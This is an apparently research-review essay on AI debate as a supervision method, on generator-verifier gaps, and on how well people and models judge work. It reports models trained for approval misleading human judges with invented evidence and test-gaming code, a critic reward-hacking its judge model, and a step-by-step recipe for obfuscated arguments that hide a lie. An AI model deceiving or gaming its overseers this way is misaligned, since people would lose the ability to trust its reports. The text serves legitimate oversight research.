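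The ratings therefore contain patterns that a model can learn but the untrained judges missed. The patterns differ between qualities. A model trained only to predict novelty scored 41% to 49% on feasibility, so it had not learned to recognize good hypotheses in general.

Bao and colleagues also report that their trained models exceed the 61% agreement between human reviewers. That figure comes from reviews of over 26,000 conference submissions, so it describes different people judging full papers rather than hypotheses. Even if it applied here, exceeding it would not show that the models judge better than a reviewer, because 61% agreement would mean that each reviewer was right about 73% of the time, and the models fall short of that.

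A model trained on scientists' preferences also learns their biases. Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated them as more likely to be true. This preference may be partly justified, since they had studied the question and had reasons for their hypotheses. But a judge trained to agree with them would tend to favour familiar ideas, and its score on this test would not show whether those ideas were better.

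Untrained judges have a different bias, toward hypotheses written by models. DeepSeek R1 scored the models' hypotheses 7.30 for novelty and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues found no support for this preference in the scientists' ratings. A model that used such scores to choose between its own idea and a person's would often choose its own because of this bias.

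### Is any of this a generator-verifier gap?

Almost all of these figures measure only judging. If a model picks the better proposal 60% of the time, we can't tell from that whether it judges better than it produces, because we don't know how good its own proposals are on the same scale.

*Ideation Arena* comes closer, because the same 14 models wrote proposals and judged them. But it rates a proposal by how often it wins and a judge by how often it agrees with the researchers, so the difference between the two figures is meaningless. The rankings can still show whether the best producers are also the best judges.

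| Model | Rank as producer (of 14) | Rank as judge (of 14) | Agreement with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 9 | 64.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 2 | 7 | 64.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3 | 2 | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 1 | 72.6% |
| Grok 4 | 12 | 3 | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 59.5% |

On this test, a model's skill at producing research ideas is a poor guide to its skill at judging them. The correlation between the two rankings is only 0.06 across all 14 models, whereas in mathematics better solvers were generally better verifiers. Ten of the 14 models scored between 62.8% and 65.9% as judges, so the order in the middle of that ranking means little. But GPT-5.1, which wrote the best proposals, was an average judge, and the proposals by Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, were average.

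Researchers can measure a gap without an answer key. The best-of-2 comparison that Saunders and colleagues made on summaries would also work for research proposals. A model would write two proposals for each question and pick one, and experts who did not know its choice would say which they preferred. If they preferred the chosen proposal more than half the time, selection would have improved the proposals by the experts' standard.

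Disagreement among experts makes such a gap look smaller but does not create one. Suppose the model picks the better proposal 60% of the time, and each expert recognises the better one 80% of the time. An expert will then prefer the model's choice in

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

of pairs. It would take about 270 independent comparisons to distinguish this from 50% with reasonable confidence. If the experts share the model's biases, however, they will also approve of its mistakes, and the gap will look larger than it is.

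TASTE contains a small part of this experiment. Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals and was also one of the judges, so when it chose between two proposals for the same question, it was verifying its own work. But there are only 18 such pairs, and the model had already helped to select the proposals in them. The results suggest that the model gains little from judging again after repeated selection, but they don't measure what the first round of selection achieved.

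The two workflows in *InsightPro* differ partly in how much selection they involve. In one, five separate sessions each submit their best idea. In the other, six agents write 30 ideas and discuss them, and a separate selector picks five. With GPT-6 Astra as the generator, one model judge scored the second workflow slightly higher for contribution (3.41 versus 3.35 out of 5), while the other judge's scores showed no difference. The agents also revised their ideas during the discussion, so even this small gain can't be credited entirely to selection. Because models gave the scores, the gain could also reflect preferences shared by the selector and the judge.

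The same study also compared models' ideas with later research. Systems were given only research published before a certain date and proposed up to ten ideas, which two models compared with a paper that appeared later. In the best workflow, at least one idea used the same mechanism as the later paper, or a closely related one, for 21% of papers according to one judge and 11% according to the other. But the score counts the best of the ten ideas, and nobody tested whether a model could pick that idea out. Testing this would put producing and judging on the same scale, although publication is an imperfect measure of whether an idea is good. The generators might also have seen some of the later papers during training.

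*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) offers stronger evidence about how well models produce. It tests how well they design experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model plans an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the results to plan the next. The score depends on how much computing time the model needs to match the best human attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt at each task, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37.

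So the best models can design experiments better than experts, while several frontier models choose between research proposals little better than chance. The two tests differ in too many ways to show that producing research is now easier for models than judging it, which would be the reverse of the slogan about verification. In *TasteVal*, the model works on a fixed problem and sees the results of each experiment, so it can correct a poor choice, whereas in TASTE it must judge the value of a whole project before anyone has run any experiments. Sherburn describes choosing interesting problems as a separate part of research taste, which *TasteVal* does not measure.

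A fairer comparison would be to show a model several of its own experimental plans for one of the *TasteVal* problems, ask which would make the most progress, and then run them all. The results would provide the missing answer key and show how much better the chosen plans were than the model's average plan. This would not cover questions whose answers take years to emerge, but it would test a model's judgement of research against experimental results rather than opinion.

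Creative work has been studied even less in this way. Davidson and colleagues describe an aesthetic gap, where someone recognises good work but can't match it. This is probably the most familiar kind of gap in everyday life, but there appears to be no published measurement of it that puts current models' writing and judging on one scale. The nearest evidence is that Wang and colleagues' models gave fewer of the experts' reasons on creative writing than on the main test, but this result concerns the models' explanations rather than the quality of their writing. To measure the gap itself, researchers could have a model write several stories to the same brief and choose the best, then ask readers who don't know its choice to compare that story with another from the batch.

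## How well do people judge work they could not produce?

Debate ultimately relies on human verdicts, so it matters how well people judge AI work. Most research measures how accurately people judge the work, but not whether they could have done it themselves. It is therefore better evidence about whether people can check the work accurately than about whether checking it is easier than producing it.

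### People and models side by side

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that people usually have to understand a kind of work before they can produce it at an expert level, whereas a model trained to imitate expert work may produce it without that understanding. The researchers compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, news summaries and common-sense questions.

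In the first test, people and models chose the correct answer from a list. Crowd workers also judged whether answers written by models and by people were acceptable. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model was better than people at producing answers but worse at choosing them, and on 7 datasets both models showed this pattern. The models' weakness was clearest when the wrong options were only subtly wrong. GPT-4 always chose the right news summary when the wrong ones were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they contained small factual changes. People were accurate in both cases.

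In the second test, models answered questions about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that Bob, the architect, had sketched it once. People answered questions about the models' text more accurately than the models did. They also answered 96–98% of questions about computer-generated pictures correctly, compared with 85–93% for the best model on each set. However, the models answering these questions had not made the pictures; a different model had.

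The evidence about people in this comparison is weaker than the evidence about models. West and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people can answer questions about their own writing. In the first test, different people wrote and chose the answers, and each human choice was the majority vote of three workers who had passed a qualifying round. GPT-4 also wrote the subtly wrong summaries, while a person wrote the correct ones, so some of GPT-4's fall to 19% may reflect a bias towards its own style.

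The results show that people's advantage over models was in judging, but not that models judge worse than they produce. When asked to write text under constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with given words in the third, seventh and tenth places, GPT-4 was often better at checking its text than at writing it.

No one appears to have repeated the comparison with people and newer models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, the nearest later evidence, suggests the opposite result. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus scored 0.93 to 0.96 when they judged whether individual answers were acceptable. They scored lower when they had to list the acceptable answers themselves, by 0.26 and 0.08 on one family of tasks. But the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning, and the task differs from the 2023 ones.

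### Paid reviewers and model critics

McAleese and colleagues also tested people in their bug-finding experiments. OpenAI's paid reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and look things up, but they found far fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did, including a version of ChatGPT with no special training as a critic.

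McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers' short lists of comments, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries. They add that some people could surely beat the models, but that these reviewers were typical of those who check ChatGPT's training data. The choice of bugs doesn't explain the result, since the people inserting them were told to pick bugs that a model critic missed at least one time in three.

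The researchers then tried programs containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, which an earlier reviewer had already caught. Raters preferred the trained critic's reviews to those of unaided people 62.8% of the time, and preferred reviews by people who started from the critic's comments to unaided reviews 60.4% of the time. The aided reviews were much more complete than the unaided ones. They also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than the critic's own reviews, because aided reviewers often deleted the critic's comments and so filtered out some of the false criticism.

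The raters had an advantage over a debate judge because they saw a description of a known bug before they compared the critiques. On ordinary poor answers without such a description, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. It seems to be easier to recognise a good critique when the rater already knows the flaw.

Critiques also led reviewers to mark down work that someone had already approved. The critic looked for problems in ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time. This comparison exaggerates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. Some reviewers may also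 have believed false critiques.

An experiment in the paper's appendix, in which the correct answers were known, was less encouraging. Reviewers saw two programs for a difficult competition problem, one correct and one faulty, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose between them and couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and the critiques made no significant difference. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct program, while the critic, an early version, had only one attempt at finding the flaw. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this imbalance in computation is why the critiques didn't help.

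In 2022, labellers found more flaws in summaries when they had model critiques, but critiques do not reliably help people judge work at the limit of the models' ability. There appears to be no published controlled test from 2025 or 2026 of how accurately people judge code written by current models.

### Training on human approval

The bugs in those experiments were either ordinary mistakes or ones that people had inserted deliberately. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to win approval makes its errors harder for people to catch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly, usually by using a second model to predict the ratings.

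The researchers trained small models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from either a model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments or one trained on general preferences between chatbot responses. In the second task, a model wrote programs. Reviewers in a pilot study mostly ran a few simple tests, so the researchers based the reward on passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

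The final judges were people who didn't know which version of a model had produced each answer. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question answering had three minutes per answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
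|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column includes only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so its figures do not reflect a change in which questions they failed. People also did not try less hard. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

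The trained models' arguments were more consistent and used invented or selective evidence more convincingly. One faulty program from a trained model passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but typically failed a reviewer's first test. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, so reviewers relied more on the simple tests it had learned to pass.

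These results support the earlier worry about rewarding a model for a judge's approval. Nobody instructed the models to deceive, and models rewarded for being correct misled people far less often.

The reading task was very hard, however. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, several times more than most people can read in three minutes, so the judges did little better than chance (a 50% error rate) even before training, and they did worse after one kind of training. The programming result is more informative because reviewers started with a clearer ability to judge. But only ten people took part, and they had no critic to help them.

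### Checking facts with a stronger AI

A newer experiment at Google DeepMind used real answers and gave people more help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers, who could search the web, to check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini model. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. The answer key came from more careful human raters, so any mistake the workers shared with those raters would be marked correct.

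The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and the share of checks that agreed was a useful measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was 60.5% accurate and people were 71.3% accurate. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The gain was small because those sentences made up only 15% of the total, but it shows that a judge who is less accurate on average can still add information if their errors differ from the AI's.

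How much the AI helped depended on what it showed people. In a second round on the same 280 sentences, unaided workers were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdict brought no reliable improvement, because workers followed the AI when it was wrong as well as when it was right.

| Help from the AI | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
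|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Jain and colleagues also tried a brief form of debate, showing workers one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not, with no chance for either side to respond to the other. Workers were no more accurate than without help, and significantly less accurate than with the evidence alone. The arguments did not make workers more likely to follow the AI's mistakes, but they didn't help when the AI was right either, so workers may have ignored them.

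With evidence and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3%. Practice may account for part of that gain, because the assisted verdicts came from a later round open to people who had already taken part. In a round after that, unaided individuals from the same pool reached 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. People can get considerably better at checking, and a single session with new judges can't measure that improvement.

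### Grading proofs

Most recent figures on how well people judge mathematical proofs measure agreement between human graders, because expert grades are usually the answer key. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question in a university course. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini graded each answer using a marking scheme and the instructor's solution.

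The two human graders agreed on the quality of 86.7% of the parts, far more often than the safety researchers agreed when comparing research proposals. If the graders were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right about 93% of the time. The same calculation gives 82% for the part where they agreed least, which was 70% of the time. When they disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error.

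The model agreed with the graduates on 67.3% of parts and with the undergraduates on 62.7%. It often found real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the graders did, or took marks off for skipped steps that the course allowed. These figures therefore can't show which grader was better at detecting errors. In addition, the graders could probably have written the student proofs they were judging.

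Research-level mathematics is closer to what debate judges would face. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several mathematicians graded models' answers to 18 research-level questions. Agreement was at least 80% on nine questions, between 60% and 79% on eight, and lower on one. Some secondary graders marked a solution wrong because they didn't know of a real theorem the model had cited. The researchers expect fewer such mistakes from the main graders, who knew their own questions better. Graders agreed more about whether a solution succeeded than about what had gone wrong in a failed one.

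Graders' confidence does not show that their grades are accurate. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked fewer than 3% of the grades for AI-written proofs as uncertain, but a judge who overlooks an error has no reason to feel unsure. The judges also reported that lists of possible problems from o4-mini made them faster and better at finding errors. Agreement between judges did not change significantly, which the researchers take as a sign that the lists introduced no bias, but this is not evidence that accuracy improved.

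*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an automatic grader sometimes identified details that human graders might have missed, but failed to identify some high-level logical errors. Like the fact-checking results, this suggests that people and models miss different things. To measure how often experts accept false proofs, researchers would need proofs with errors they already know about, such as planted mistakes, and graders who haven't seen the answer.

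### The cost of checking

Careful checking takes a lot of expert time. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models grade university-level proofs, needed more than 1,000 hours of work from 48 people with advanced training. Two of them graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

Without that much time, people leave things unchecked. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Several were impressed that AI reviewers had read a paper's code and found faults in it, and one said a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code". But another admitted they had not read all the code, so they could not be certain the criticism was right. At least one scientist checked an AI reviewer's claims with Claude Code, another AI system, which is a weak check if the two systems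 make the same mistakes.

Software projects show signs of the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined proposed code changes in open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes made with AI, and fell below 30% for the most heavily automated contributors. By June 2026, review comments per line had fallen to 36% of the overall early 2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and to 46% of it on other changes. This suggests that people are paying less attention, but not that they are missing more bugs, since cleaner code also needs fewer comments.

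Theoretical computer scientists have changed their rules in response to similar pressure. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The 2027 committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why it matters. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665. Even if only one committee member reads each paper, each of the 99 members would have about 17 to read.

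The rise happened despite a new limit of five submissions per author. The committee now also publishes submissions with their authors' names, and STOC's call for papers allows reviewers to use AI with the authors' consent. These measures show how work has shifted from writing to checking. A mathematician may still find a proof easier to check than to write, but once AI does the writing, the expert's reading takes more time than the writing.

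We can't tell from the number of submissions whether reviewers' verdicts have become less accurate, or how many of the new papers are wrong. The committee says it is concerned about the volume of submissions, mediocre papers, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their results.

Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining their work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. This saves time because a talk is much quicker to judge than a proof, but an author can explain a false proof well or a correct one badly.

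## How far does a measured gap support debate's claim?

A liar loses a debate only if the opponent notices the lie, explains it and convinces the judge. Even then, honesty is the better strategy only if a debater can't defeat a true answer just as easily by inventing an objection to it. Debate's central claim therefore depends on four conditions, and different measurements are relevant to each.

- Detection: the opponent can tell that the answer is wrong. Most published measurements concern this link. The most direct is a verifier's true negative rate, because the size of a generator-verifier gap also depends on how good the generator was.
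- Statement: the opponent can say what is wrong. Tests of the critique gap bear on this link, as do studies of right verdicts with wrong reasons. In the olympiad proofs described earlier, for example, GPT-5 sometimes rejected a flawed solution without locating the first error.
- Confirmation: the judge accepts a true objection, even after the liar has replied. Experiments that show critiques to people bear on this link, but in almost all of them nobody defends the flawed answer.
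- Resistance: the judge rejects false objections to sound answers. There is almost no separate evidence on this link. Researchers often count the false alarms a critic raises, but seldom how often a judge believes them.

### How the links combine

The figures in this table are invented for illustration. The first column describes answers with ordinary mistakes, and the second describes answers that a debater built to mislead the judge.

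| | Ordinary mistakes | Built to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent detects the flaw | 90% | 60% |
| Opponent states it, having detected it | 70% | 70% |
| Judge confirms it, once stated | 85% | 50% |
| Liar is caught (product of the three) | 54% | 21% |
| Lying wins | 46% | 79% |
| False objection beats a true answer | 15% | 25% |
| Honesty wins | 85% | 75% |

When mistakes are ordinary, a debater wins far more often by being honest, so training on the judge's verdicts would reward honesty. But the verdicts are not reliable. If half of all opening answers were false, the judge would decide correctly 69% of the time, and about 35% of winning answers would be false.

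When answers are designed to mislead, debaters who lie win slightly more often than honest ones, so the same training would teach debaters to lie. Most of the change comes from the judge, who now confirms a true objection only half the time and accepts more false ones.

In general, honesty earns more reward than lying when the share of liars caught exceeds the share of true answers rejected because of false objections. Equivalently, the balanced accuracy of the judge's verdicts must be above 50%. A modest advantage is therefore enough to favor honesty, provided that training can pick up a small difference in rewards. With better detection alone, the opponent in the first column would catch the liar at most 60% of the time, even if it detected every flaw.

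The calculation assumes that a false answer loses only when the opponent finds a real flaw. But an opponent who has found none can still make one up, and the judge may reject the answer for that bad reason. In the second column, the opponent has no real flaw to state in 58% of debates. If invented objections succeeded in 25% of those, lying would win only 64% of the time, and honesty would again be the better strategy. Lying remains the better strategy only if invented objections succeed less than about 7% of the time against misleading answers. The rate could be that low, since a liar would choose answers that the judge is reluctant to give up, but nobody appears to have measured it.

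### Debate may work without a gap

The first two links don't require a model to be better at judging answers than at producing them. The debaters are equally capable, so Alice may be able to refute Bob because she could have answered the question herself. In the prime-counting game, she does as much work as he does and still wins.

The judge needs to be able to check only the last step of the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge doesn't know what most of the words mean, so the debate continues until they disagree about a single logical inference that the judge can follow. A measurement of how well the judge could assess the whole proof would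 be weak evidence of how well the judge could check that inference.

Whether debate helps may depend instead on the debaters' advantage over the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments by Elasky and colleagues showed debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong. A model could meet that condition without having a generator-verifier gap of its own.

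The rules of the game also affect how hard it is to lie. In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the honest player won 88.9% of six-pixel games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it, but only 74.4% when the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The judging program was the same in both versions, so the difference came entirely from how much the liar had to commit to.

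Irving and colleagues also tried a game in which people argued about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. Suppose Alice truthfully says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle too. Each lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and each debater may reveal one real pixel to settle a dispute. The researchers found lying "extremely difficult" in informal play, but they ran no formal experiment.

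In both games, the judge had evidence that nobody could fake and no stake in the answer. Ordinary debates guarantee neither. Irving and colleagues worry that Alice may make a false statement the judge already believes. Bob's refutation may then rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not, so the argument never reaches a step the judge will check fairly. They suggest using several judges, training them, or giving more weight to the better ones, but they leave open whether people are good enough judges.

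### Ordinary mistakes and chosen lies

Even a large gap may not be enough to support debate's claim, because nearly all the measurements use mistakes that a generator made while trying to be right, whereas a liar can choose which errors to make. In the digit experiment, the program's errors were spread fairly widely across the digits when it saw randomly chosen pixels, but when a liar chose half of the pixels, most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9.

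Irving and colleagues think the problem came from the rules, which let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater therefore couldn't point to an empty space where an 8 would have had a stroke. Dishonest debaters exploited this weakness, which didn't show up in the program's average accuracy.

An average can therefore hide how often a liar would win. If opponents catch 95% of one kind of lie and 12% of another, and the two kinds are equally common, the average is about 54%, as in the first column of the illustration. A liar who has learned the difference will tell only the second kind and win 88% of the time. Training a model for approval can teach it to choose lies this way without anyone intending it, as happened when people became worse at catching trained models' errors. Stronger generators also make subtler mistakes even when they aren't trying to deceive.

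Debate's defenders reply that the critic learns too, because it trains against the liar's latest answers, whereas a fixed judge working alone has no such help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes a Google DeepMind experiment that tested this on competition mathematics. When the researchers trained a single model to win a judge model's approval, approval kept rising while true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When a second model criticised each solution, accuracy rose higher and then levelled off. This recovered about 45% of the difference in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

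Brown-Cohen and Kenton also argue that false objections matter less than they seem to, because after training developers keep only the first debater's opening answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney, who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts are. In their view, the critic may lie as long as the first debater's opening answers become more correct. The illustration partly supports them, since honesty is still the better strategy in the first column even though false objections beat 15% of true answers.

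The judge's resistance to false objections is the part of the argument with the least evidence, and a lack of it nearly defeated Brown-Cohen and Kenton's method. Their critic learned to write in bold and capital letters and to insist that solutions contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In early runs with no limit on the length of its visible criticism, it fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed. A judge that rejects true answers about as often as false ones gives no useful training signal. Limiting the length prevented the collapse, but they acknowledge that it might also keep the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

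### Flaws that neither side can find

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can say where. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and found no remedy for it. They had run debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges, and had changed the rules several times to stop other dishonest tactics. For example, a liar could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so they let the opponent question a teammate of the liar who had seen only the early part of the debate.

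Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but finding those numbers is extremely hard. A liar can deny that it has any smaller prime factors by making two claims, that it has none below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which. If the debater could always tell, repeating the question with different values of X would reveal the factors. In the prime-counting game, the honest player could always identify the false half only because both players had unlimited computing power.

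The honest debater's argument is a proof that the quick test works. The liar can reply that one of its steps must be wrong, without saying which. The judge then hears two arguments, and each debater says that the other's contains an error somewhere. If the judge checks a few steps in each argument, those steps will probably all be correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular lie would succeed, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find even when they exist, while a mistake in a short proof would be easier to spot. They are more concerned about arguments where nobody can give the judge such an explanation. They believe a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they studied.

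A liar can use a general recipe to build such arguments. To defend a false conclusion F, the liar picks a claim A that is about 50% likely to be true and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The second statement is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false, so an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which one to attack. The liar can then defend each statement by splitting it in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

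Of the four links, detection is perfect and statement almost always fails. A model could therefore have a large generator-verifier gap, reject every such argument, and still lose the debate. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments about physics, which already had around 30 steps with less than half of each complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step for the honest side to win. If each step independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, a 30-step argument would contain an error 26% of the time. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to search through, or if it would take many errors to overturn it.

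*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later discussion of the problem, attributes it to a mismatch in length. A system's reasoning may be short, but too long for the system to write out when broken into steps a person can judge. Similarly, an expert can have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to justify that confidence to a layperson step by step.

Readers of the 2020 post proposed two ways around this. The first was for the honest debater to change the subject and argue that the opponent's argument has a suspicious structure. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will become messy but be unable to prove it to a judge. The second was to make both sides write out their whole arguments in advance, so that each could quote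 the other's unsupported steps. This works only for arguments short enough to write out.

A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, but nobody had tested this systematically. The recipe shows that obfuscated arguments can exist, but there is no good estimate of how often a capable model could build a convincing one for a question people care about.

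Researchers have since designed a version of debate, called prover-estimator debate, to deal with the problem. One side breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so it doesn't have to know which part is false. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions and still found that the incentives were misaligned. The design may solve the problem in theory, but it hasn't yet been shown to do so in training.

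### Do liars lose in practice?

Debates between people give the clearest evidence of which links fail. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly experienced debaters to argue about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. One side defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both could show the judge verified quotations. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they heard from only one person, who was equally likely to be defending the right or the wrong answer.

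The judges reached the wrong verdict in about 24 of 154 debates. In 46% of these, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which is a failure of detection or statement. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, which is a failure of confirmation. Some debates had both problems. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues are optimistic that better debaters and better-trained judges would make fewer of these errors.

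But better debaters would also be better liars. People who argued alone for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at it, perhaps because its training had encouraged honesty. When it was the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended a wrong answer, and only 74% if it defended the right one. A test can therefore show an advantage for truth simply because the liar is unskilled. Michael and colleagues warn that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

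Those debaters argued for whichever side they were given. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's beliefs also matter. In their view, a debater that sincerely defends a false answer isn't lying and may argue as well as an honest opponent defending the truth.

The researchers began with 300 questions of morality or opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Four models, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered each question five times. The researchers treated a model's most common answer as its belief, and kept the 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. Each model then debated every other model on both sides of each question, with three turns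 per debater. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. The researchers gave each model two chess-style ratings, one for debates in which it argued for its belief and one for debates in which it argued against it. The models also differed greatly in overall persuasiveness. When both sides spoke at the same time, o3 won 80% of its debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 61% of those with Claude Sonnet 4.

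Carro and colleagues conclude that their results support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs. In these debates, an average of 84.5% of its verdicts on a given question favored the same side, whoever argued for it. Many of the questions also have answers on which most models would agree, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. A debater defending its belief would then often be on the side the judge already preferred, and would win more often even if it argued no better.

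The existing debates could help separate the two explanations. On questions where two models hold opposite beliefs, researchers could compare how often the judge accepts a given side when the model defending it believes it and when the model doesn't. If believers still won more often after researchers adjusted for the models' general skill, that would be much better evidence that insincerity weakens an argument.

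Another result makes the first harder to interpret. GPT-5 compared arguments that a single model wrote for and against its own belief, without being told which were which. It rated the arguments against that belief clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and leads to more elaborate arguments, as it does in people. Debaters defending an unpopular side may also need to explain more. Either way, a judge that favors well-constructed arguments could favor ones the debater doesn't believe.

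Speaking order also mattered when the debaters took turns, with the second speaker winning significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings. Any comparison of lying with refuting therefore has to separate the advantage of being right from the advantage of speaking last.

The study also tested which side models defend when they can choose. Irving and colleagues hoped that this freedom would encourage honesty, because a debater can always defend the truth and both debaters may agree. But when the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's belief, the models often switched to the side that judge would prefer, which they rarely did without the description. This isn't surprising, since the instructions told them to win, but it shows that a debater's choice of side can depend on what it expects the judge to like.

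*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) finds that truth has little natural advantage in persuading people when there is no opposing debater. People answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed some of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Across four experiments, true answers were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident in their position. People who weren't told which answers were correct were persuaded 48% of the time by an assistant that had always been wrong and 38% of the time by one that had always been right. With feedback after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%.

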